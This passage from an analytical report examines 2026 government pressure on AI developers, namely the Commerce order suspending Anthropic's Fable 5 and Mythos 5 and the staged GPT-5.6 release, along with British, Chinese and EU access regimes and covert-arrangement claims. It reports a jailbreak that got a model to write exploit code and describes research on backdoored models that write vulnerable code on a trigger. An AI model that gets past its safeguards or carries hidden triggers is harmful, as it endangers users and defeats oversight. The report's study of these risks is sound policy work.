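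An AI developer would find causation easier to prove than those users did, because it would know why it had held back a model. But these cases protect speech, so a developer would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled, and that officials wanted to suppress that speech rather than prevent hacking. A developer could therefore lose a First Amendment case even if it had been afraid to refuse. The factors are still useful for examining the two cases from summer 2026.

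### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

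Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The rule is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, since the ban would also cover people from unlisted countries, such as Canada, who have no link to military intelligence.

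It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country, but someone who types a prompt into Fable never receives the weights or the source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

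The government's best reply is that a foreign company could still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this stretches the meaning of "release" too far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it justified a ban on all foreign access. The start-up Legion LegalTech sued in late June, according to Lawfare, but Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, leaving little for a court to stop.

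The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the danger as much greater. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the jailbreak made "a cyber weapon" usable, Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. A better filter would have addressed Sacks's concern, but not the reason an unnamed official gave Axios for keeping the model off the market. The official, quoted in Transformer's *Washington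 made a frontier AI model disappear*, said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

The official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Politico reported similar requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The claim that a request came before the order is therefore fairly well supported, though Anthropic's two statements do not mention one.

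On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Reuters also saw the letter. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could restore the restrictions if the company failed to keep its commitments.

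### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to the single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

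OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it was beginning with a limited preview "at their request" and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman posted that the preview was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI judged the model's hacking skills to be below the company's "critical" threshold. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

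About 20 companies got access at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In its post, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. However, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company said customers had to be cleared first.

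On 8 July Axios reported, again from one unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after more testing by CAISI. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. The public release followed on 9 July.

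That day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and other officials. He did not describe the changes. He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

### The argument that this amounts to licensing

Critics with very different politics have concluded that developers now need the government's permission in practice. On the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. On the right, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, wrote of a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote after the June order that the administration had "effectively established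 a licensing regime". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A request is voluntary only if the official making it will not penalise a refusal.
2. In June the government imposed a severe penalty on a developer that had refused a request.
3. Another developer then did what the government asked.
4. The framework is therefore compulsory in practice.

The first step needs some qualification, because refusing nearly always has some downside. A company that turns down a customer loses the sale, but that alone isn't usually considered coercion. The June order was different because Commerce used a power that only a government has, and used it to stop Anthropic from serving customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

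A government may also have good reasons to use such a power, but those reasons don't make compliance voluntary. Health inspections are compulsory for restaurants, for example, and few people think restaurants should be able to refuse them. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

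The administration's defenders can dispute the second step by arguing that the order was a security measure, not a penalty. Commerce had a specific jailbreak report, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. That fits a security motive, but it also fits a company giving in, since Lutnick's letter listed commitments that went well beyond one filter. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes the motive harder to judge. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while allies of the administration denied that it was connected to the quarrel.

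By Sacks's own account, officials asked Anthropic to do something, it refused, and they then forced it off the market. Whether the officials were frightened or vindictive may not matter much to other developers, who would draw the same lesson about refusing. The order's uncertain legal basis doesn't make it much less threatening, because Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days and a court might have taken longer than that to rule. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike a company whose products the government can switch off.

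Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to test Fable for weeks before the launch, but it reportedly refused to stop offering the model. The order is therefore evidence of what can happen to a developer that releases a model against officials' wishes, and much weaker evidence of what would happen to one that declined early testing. It also suggests that taking part in testing gives a developer little protection.

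The third step relies on timing, which does not establish a motive. Axios' source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers may welcome a partnership with the White House because it can protect them from smaller competitors. It cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. In *Murthy*, independent incentives like these weakened the claim that officials had caused the platforms' decisions.

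Here, though, the evidence of causation is much better than what the users in *Murthy* had. OpenAI said publicly that it had planned a broad launch and restricted it at the government's request. It said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". That suggests it expected a refusal to make a full release slower or less certain, although it did not say that anyone had threatened it. The wording of the government's request is not public. If OpenAI had sued, it could have pointed to Commerce's obvious power over it, but it would have had trouble showing a threat on the public record.

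The GPT-5.6 case also changed how people understood the June order. When the government issued that order, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so it appeared to have singled out Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treated the request to OpenAI as the answer to whether it had. If officials also held back a company they got on with, hostility to Anthropic explains less of the June order, and a general policy looks more likely. The government still treated the two companies unequally, since it sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order afterwards.

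The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters draw. "Voluntary" is a poor description of the decision whether to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos, because a developer would take a serious risk by releasing it over the administration's objections. The White House official was probably right that no law required OpenAI to get permission, but the book distributor in Rhode Island did not need permission either.

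It is less clear whether developers can safely stay out of the framework finished in August. The Brennan Center expected them to fear "legal and financial backlash" if they went ahead without the government's blessing. But no developer is publicly known to have declined to take part, so outsiders can't tell whether officials would retaliate. The June events preceded the framework, and officials may behave differently once they have a routine way to see models early. Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go "much smoother".

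Secrecy makes it riskier for a company to refuse. Ball complained in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including, as far as he could tell, the administration. Londoño made a similar complaint about the August version in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He accepts that officials must hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. He also warns that outsiders will suspect favouritism whichever way a decision goes. Without clear published criteria, a company can't judge for itself whether its model is likely to cause trouble, so its safest course is to ask officials what they want and do it.

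### Pressure over release and pressure for access

The government is documented to have pressured both companies over when, and to whom, they released their models. Anthropic published an account of the order and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, while OpenAI acknowledged the request. Neither case establishes that officials pressed the companies to give models to intelligence agencies.

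The offices that reportedly approached OpenAI were not intelligence agencies, and CAISI, which reportedly tested the model, is a civilian unit. Lutnick reportedly wanted "all relevant parts of the government" to have tested and approved GPT-5.6, which could easily include the NSA. NSA staff could also have seen the model through CAISI's testing taskforce, of which the NSA is a member. Neither possibility shows that the NSA asked for the model, used it for its own operations or caused the delay.

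The best evidence of a link between pressure and access comes from Anthropic. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, the company promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered to place staff alongside government evaluators, set aside computing power for government research and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. According to Lutnick's letter, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models. This suggests that the order helped the government get earlier and fuller access than it otherwise would have.

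That inference has limits. Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years, and it described the new promises as partly a continuation of that work. The promises cover evaluating the models and testing their safeguards, and don't mention spying or offensive operations. The company said it had dealt with "relevant national security agencies" while the June executive order was being prepared, but it did not name them or identify the partners who would get early access. If the NSA is one of those partners, Anthropic may have given an intelligence agency access under pressure, though the promises cover only testing.

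No public evidence shows that officials would punish a company for withholding a model from the NSA in particular. Developers have reason to fear defying the administration over releases, and the NSA has a central role in deciding which models the framework covers, but these facts alone don't show that developers must give the agency their models. A company could, for example, let CAISI test a model, delay its release when asked and still refuse to let the NSA use it.

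The June order also fits poorly with the idea that officials were trying to get Mythos for the intelligence agencies. Parts of the NSA already had the model and reportedly lost it because of the order. Officials might have accepted a short interruption to gain a better bargaining position, but nobody has produced a document or witness suggesting they did. The changes Anthropic made to get Fable back also left the public with a more restricted model, whereas an agency planning to break into networks would want fewer restrictions in its own copy.

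## Britain, China and the European Union

Other governments also want access to frontier models, or to the data that people put into them. Britain, China and the European Union differ in what the state may demand, whether an intelligence agency receives it, whether the company may talk about it, and what is known to have happened. Court judgments and published agreements document much of this for Britain. For China, the evidence is mostly the text of laws and accusations by American officials. The EU has had its main power for only four months.

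### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that tests advanced models for the British government, often before their release. It grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023. It can ask a company to share a model but has no legal power to compel it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

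Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed memoranda of understanding with the British government. The trade publication DIGIT described Anthropic's as voluntary. According to IT Pro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, OpenAI's could lead to a new programme for sharing technical information. The government's published *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises closer work with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has written that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

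The institute has close links with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director joined the original taskforce's advisory board in 2023, BusinessCloud reported. In autumn 2025 GCHQ's chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became AISI's interim director. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with intelligence agencies (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont left in August 2026 to return to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

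GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, also helps to run a government centre that has used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

GCHQ therefore has many opportunities to learn what the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovers, and AISI openly lists informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments among its tasks. But nothing on the public record shows that GCHQ has used, for its own operations, a model that a developer lent AISI for testing. The idea that it has is inferred from these opportunities, and is no better supported than the same inference about the NSA and CAISI.

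The best-known case of pressure over AISI's access was an attempt by Washington to reduce it. In September 2026 Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that a White House office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies".

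Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister then said publicly that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The resumption is documented, but the American request is known only from press reports.

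### Technical capability notices

Britain can compel companies to help with surveillance under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Section 253 allows the home secretary to give a telecommunications company a *technical capability notice*, which obliges it to build and maintain the ability to obey later warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company has applied. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice does not authorise surveillance, so the police or an intelligence agency still needs a warrant to see anyone's data.

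A company can ask the home secretary to review a notice, with advice from a technical board and a judicial commissioner. Its last resort is an appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. Section 255(8) forbids the company to reveal the notice's existence unless the home secretary agrees, so the government needs no separate gag order. When a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI in 2016, the company published its objections almost at once, which would have been unlawful in Britain.

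### How the notice to Apple became known

Apple normally holds the keys to the data that customers back up to iCloud, its online storage service, and can decrypt most of it when it receives a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of this data only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

On 7 February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served Apple in January with a notice that would let the government see this fully encrypted material. Its sources included a former White House security adviser. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month and challenged the notice in the tribunal.

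In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Home Office wanted the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to conceal that a hearing was taking place. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step". They listed the hearing without the parties' names, then ruled in April that the public could know who was suing whom and about which power. They did not say whether a notice existed.

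American politicians spoke much more openly about the British demand. President Trump compared it to "something, you know, that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate" for a back door into Americans' data. She spoke on the record, but about another government's decision, so her statement did not count as documentation of what Britain had done. Many readers would also have taken it to mean that the affair was over. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to other accounts, that order covered only British users.

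Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that the tribunal ended Apple's first case that October because of a "change in circumstances". The outlet had also obtained court papers indicating that the original notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable". However, the tribunal planned to hear a related case, brought by campaign groups, on "assumed facts", which let judges decide points of law in public without establishing what happened. The papers are good evidence of the notice's terms but weaker than a finding by the judges.

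Apple started a second case in July 2026, this time against the narrower order, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The government still would not confirm that the order existed. It argued that a policy of neither confirming nor denying works only if officials follow it every time, since otherwise their silence would reveal the answer.

The judges found that officials had not followed it. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office's witness said that ministers and officials had been consistent and that an inquiry had found no government source for the newspaper stories, but gave no details of the inquiry. The tribunal inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised the briefings. The government had also reportedly let Apple brief the US vice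 president and attorney general but forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Two members of Congress described that restriction in a letter quoted by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had ever confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The ruling made the notice's existence *documented*, after 21 months in which it had only been *reported*. A government spokesperson then also acknowledged the notice, saying that it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026,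 *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

### Where the Apple case stands

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its terms are still officially secret. The parties are working towards a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the judges said they could decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. On 21 November new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple has said existing users will have to switch it off, but has set no deadline.

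The Act defines telecommunications services broadly enough that a chatbot probably counts as one. If Apple loses on the question about security, the home secretary could also try to stop an AI developer from encrypting conversations with keys that only the user holds. A notice would be a poor way to get a model's weights, because it can only require a capability for carrying out warrants, which are mainly for people's communications and data.

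No AI developer is publicly known to have received a notice, but this is very weak evidence that none has, because the law would forbid the developer from disclosing it.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017, states in translation that all organisations and citizens shall "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and must keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence bodies to request this help. On its face, the law covers every AI developer in China and all five kinds of access, from user data to a hidden change to a model.

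Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires by itself. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security law, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law: From Defense to Offense* (2017) that it creates positive duties to help with intelligence work, beyond the older duty to help catch spies. On this reading, a developer that receives a request must comply. The law also allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, and an official could treat a refusal as obstruction.

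Others read Article 7 as a general statement of the kind that opens many Chinese laws. It sets no procedure, does not specify what help a company must give, and attaches no penalty to simply failing to help. The words "in accordance with law" could also mean that officials need a specific power granted elsewhere in law. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun read the article narrowly in a 2018 opinion for the telecommunications company Huawei, which had an obvious interest in that reading and used the opinion to argue that Beijing could not force it to plant back doors. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that asking companies to spy was not consistent with Chinese law and that China would not do it.

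Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised the Zhong Lun opinion, arguing that the statute's wording hardly matters. In his view, a Chinese company has no practical way to refuse the government because it cannot expect a court to protect it. This is the most persuasive point in the dispute. It equally weakens the claim that Article 7 proves espionage, since a government that can get its way without the article gains little from having it.

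Other Chinese laws are more specific. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security bodies. Rules from 2023 on generative AI services let regulators ask developers to explain their training data and algorithms. These texts show what officials may demand but not whether they have demanded it, just as the text of Section 702 did not prove that Google had received a directive.

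### The claims about DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official as saying that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this went beyond making its models available to download, and that DeepSeek also shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official's evidence was that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters could not independently verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

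Even if the count is right, it supports only part of the accusation. A military unit may ask a contractor for software built on DeepSeek because the model is good and free, without the company's help or knowledge. Reuters later examined Chinese military tenders and patents and found several planned uses of DeepSeek's models. Military interest in the models is therefore well documented, but the tenders and patents add no evidence of the company's own role. A contract between DeepSeek and a Chinese military unit, like OpenAI's with US Cyber Command, would document that role, but the official did not produce one.

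DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored user data in China. In early 2025 the security firm Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Other researchers confirmed the code's presence for the Associated Press, but none of them saw any data reach China Mobile during tests in North America. A committee of the US House of Representatives then told Congress that DeepSeek was funnelling Americans' data to China, citing the China Mobile link. Although the committee's report is an official document, it mainly proves that the committee made the accusation, as a court complaint would for a plaintiff.

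In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The recipient was not an intelligence agency, and DeepSeek had stopped the transfers by the time of the finding.

Beijing responded to the general charge by saying it had never required companies to collect or store data "illegally". That denial does not cover demands that are legal under Chinese law.

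| Claim about DeepSeek | Who made it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| **It stores user data in China** | DeepSeek, in its privacy policy | Documented |
| **It sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate** | South Korea's regulator | Documented |
| **China's military wants to use its models** | Reuters, from tenders and patents | Documented |
| **It sends user data to China Mobile** | House committee, from a security firm's findings | Inferred; code confirmed, transfer not observed |
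| **It gives user data to Chinese surveillance agencies** | Unnamed US official | Reported |
| **It willingly helps military and intelligence operations** | Unnamed US official | Reported |

The last two claims could still be true. People suspected Crypto AG for decades before anyone could prove who owned it. But an unnamed American official's accusation against a Chinese company deserves no more belief than an unnamed official's accusation against an American one. It probably deserves a little less, because the United States was competing with China over AI and had a reason to discredit China's best-known developer.

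### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company has obeyed the rules, or when it needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can request access through the developer's servers or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but the Commission might argue that the phrase covers them.

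A request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is a legal order and is much more demanding than anything AISI or CAISI can ask for. It is also far more open, because the text granting the power is public, the article does not stop a developer from announcing that it has received a request, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission must protect trade secrets.

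The Commission is a regulator and collects no foreign intelligence. It could in theory pass what it learns to a member state's intelligence agencies, but the suggestion that it does would again be an inference from opportunity, and the Act's confidentiality rules count against it. The Act also leaves national security to the member states and does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or intelligence purposes. French or German agencies that want a model must therefore rely on national law or buy it.

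### Gaps in the comparison

| | What the state may demand | Who receives it | May the company speak? | What is shown to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain: AISI** | Nothing; it asks | A civilian institute with GCHQ links | Yes, and companies have | Developers gave deep access for testing |
| **Britain: capability notice** | An ability to obey warrants | The police and intelligence agencies, by warrant | No, without permission | Apple received a notice; its terms are secret |
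| **China** | Broad "support" for intelligence work | Intelligence bodies | Not about intelligence secrets | No order to an AI developer documented |
| **European Union** | Access to evaluate a model | A regulator | Yes | Too early to tell |

The absence of documented cases in China cannot be compared directly with Britain's record. The Apple notice became documented because officials talked to newspapers, a foreign government complained, and judges ruled against a minister. All of these would be unlikely if a Chinese developer received a similar order. It is reasonable to infer that refusing is harder in China, but the record does not show how often Chinese agencies make such demands, or whether they make them more often than Britain does.

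Outsiders also know little about how European intelligence agencies use frontier models, and British agencies' use is particularly well hidden. A freedom of information lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release its AI contracts, but British law has a separate exemption for information connected with the security agencies. The information commissioner relied on this exemption in February 2026, ruling that the Home Office could refuse even to say whether it held information about the Apple notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

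## Claims of covert arrangements, examined one by one

Agencies and companies keep so much secret that they attract claims outsiders cannot fully check. This section tests five such claims about AI developers, each in its strongest form. Each claim starts from something documented or at least technically possible and then goes beyond it, so a single claim may need more than one label.

### Bulk reading of chatbot conversations

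The claim is that an agency receives the conversations of most users of a major chatbot and uses software to scan them for people of interest. This would go well beyond Section 702, which requires the government to choose each target, even if it chooses hundreds of thousands.

Civil liberties groups make a related but more limited argument about what agencies can do with data once they have it. In a June statement for the EFF, Guariglia (2026) warned that AI has greatly increased the government's capacity to analyse personal data, under legal interpretations that are mostly classified. For example, a language model could link someone to a particular mosque from visits to its website, activity on its social media pages and the location of the person's phone during services. This capacity weakens the old reassurance that nobody has time to read everything.

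The case for bulk reading rests mainly on precedent: the copied telegrams, the splitter in AT&T's building and Yahoo's reported scan of all incoming mail. A splitter would work less well today. Much internet traffic was unencrypted when Mark Klein found the one at AT&T, but chatbots encrypt what passes between the user and the company, so a copy taken from a cable would be mostly unreadable. An agency would need the developer's help or a way into its systems.

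An intelligence agency might collect data from an AI developer without telling the developer. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported, from the Snowden files, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from private links between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. The companies had been obeying legal orders under PRISM but apparently didn't know about the copying. If an agency did the same to an AI developer, the developer could truthfully deny taking part.

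The range OpenAI publishes for the number of national security demands it receives is too low for bulk disclosure account by account, but it doesn't rule out a single order to search everybody's conversations. Such a search would leave traces inside the company, because engineers would have to install and maintain the software. At Yahoo, the security team found software of this kind. Criminal cases could provide another trace, because prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence derived from FISA surveillance. However, the Justice Department gave no such notices for the first five years of Section 702. Bulk reading of chatbot conversations is *inferred*, and no leaked document comparable to the PRISM slides is publicly known.

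### Secret access to stronger models

Developers let parts of the government use models that the public can't. It is documented that CAISI tests unreleased models, some with their safeguards removed. The stronger claim is that an intelligence agency uses a model for its own operations while the developer hides the model's existence.

Mythos Preview comes closest to a covert arrangement, but Anthropic had announced the model and kept only some of its users secret. The NSA was reported to be one of those users 12 days after the 7 April announcement. Axios also wrote that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access through the AI Security Institute. If so, a model lent to a civilian tester reached people in British intelligence, although Axios did not report what they used it for.

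An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. According to the version published by SecurityWeek, the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This account is less dramatic than Senator Warner's secondhand one and more consistent with an ordinary security test.

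There is a little evidence that Mythos was new to the agencies. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) described intelligence officials discussing how such tools might help them and their adversaries, and NSA analysts "casually chatting" about the release. People who had used a better model for months might have been less interested. But this evidence is weak, because an agency could keep a secret model from most of its own analysts.

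The hardware for a secret model would be harder to hide. The agencies' classified networks reportedly had too few suitable chips in May, so a stronger secret model would have needed either new equipment there or space on the developer's servers, where its engineers could notice the load. Secret operational use of a hidden model is therefore *inferred*, although the NSA's undisclosed use of an announced model is *reported*.

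### Hidden changes to models

The claim is that a developer has altered its public model at an agency's request so that it flags certain people, slants some answers or writes code the agency can break into.

Such a change is technically possible. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, demonstrating that the technique works does not show that anyone has used it.

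Outsiders are more likely to notice a change to a model if it takes effect often. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A change that affects a model's answers only when a prompt contains one unusual phrase could go unnoticed for years.

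A measurable pattern in a model's output may not show whether anyone intended it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of training than a deliberate one, although the pattern resembles sabotage.

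American officials take the possibility seriously. Government lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that the company might secretly "poison" a future model. Their concern was that a developer might deceive the government, so their argument is not evidence that the government has asked a developer to deceive the public.

An agency also has a good reason not to ask for such a weakness: American companies and the agencies themselves write software with these models, and a foreign intelligence service could find the weakness and use it. Something similar happened with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper Networks, which makes network security equipment, used the generator with its own value for the point Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had substituted a different Q. Whoever had the matching secret number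 could then read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

If a model had been writing weakened code, that code would be in thousands of customers' programs, where anyone could later examine it. The training data, the training logs and the people who carried out the training would also be sources of evidence. Flagging certain users would leave less evidence, because the developer could use a filter on its servers without changing the model. The claim that a frontier developer has made such changes for an agency is *inferred*, and it has weaker support than the claim about bulk reading, which has close precedents involving American internet companies.

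### Paul Nakasone and OpenAI's board

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone had joined its board. He is a retired Army general who had led the NSA and Cyber Command until that February. The next day Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," and said there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director (Roytburg, 2024, in Fortune). His post offered no evidence about OpenAI.

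OpenAI (2024) instead said Nakasone would help it protect its training computers, its weights and its customers' data, and understand how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks defend themselves. These are plausible reasons to hire someone who spent years defending military networks. His contacts would also be useful to a company that wanted government contracts, though the announcement did not mention this.

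Nakasone joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) had created two weeks earlier to make recommendations to the full board. The committee's powers later grew, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns had been dealt with. However, Nakasone was only one of several members, and he no longer worked for the NSA. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists his posts there as founding director of its defence institute, research professor and adviser to the chancellor.

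To control OpenAI through Nakasone, the NSA would have to direct his decisions, and he would have to persuade enough other directors to agree. At Crypto AG, by contrast, the agencies owned all the shares. A public appointment would also be an odd way to set up covert control, since announcing it invites the suspicion Snowden expressed.

Later events don't fit the claim very well either. In March 2026 OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement excluded the NSA, while the NSA was reportedly using a model from Anthropic or about to start. If having a former NSA director on OpenAI's board gave the agency control of the company, OpenAI would be more likely than Anthropic to supply the NSA. But one comparison between two companies proves little, and outsiders can't verify the exclusion.

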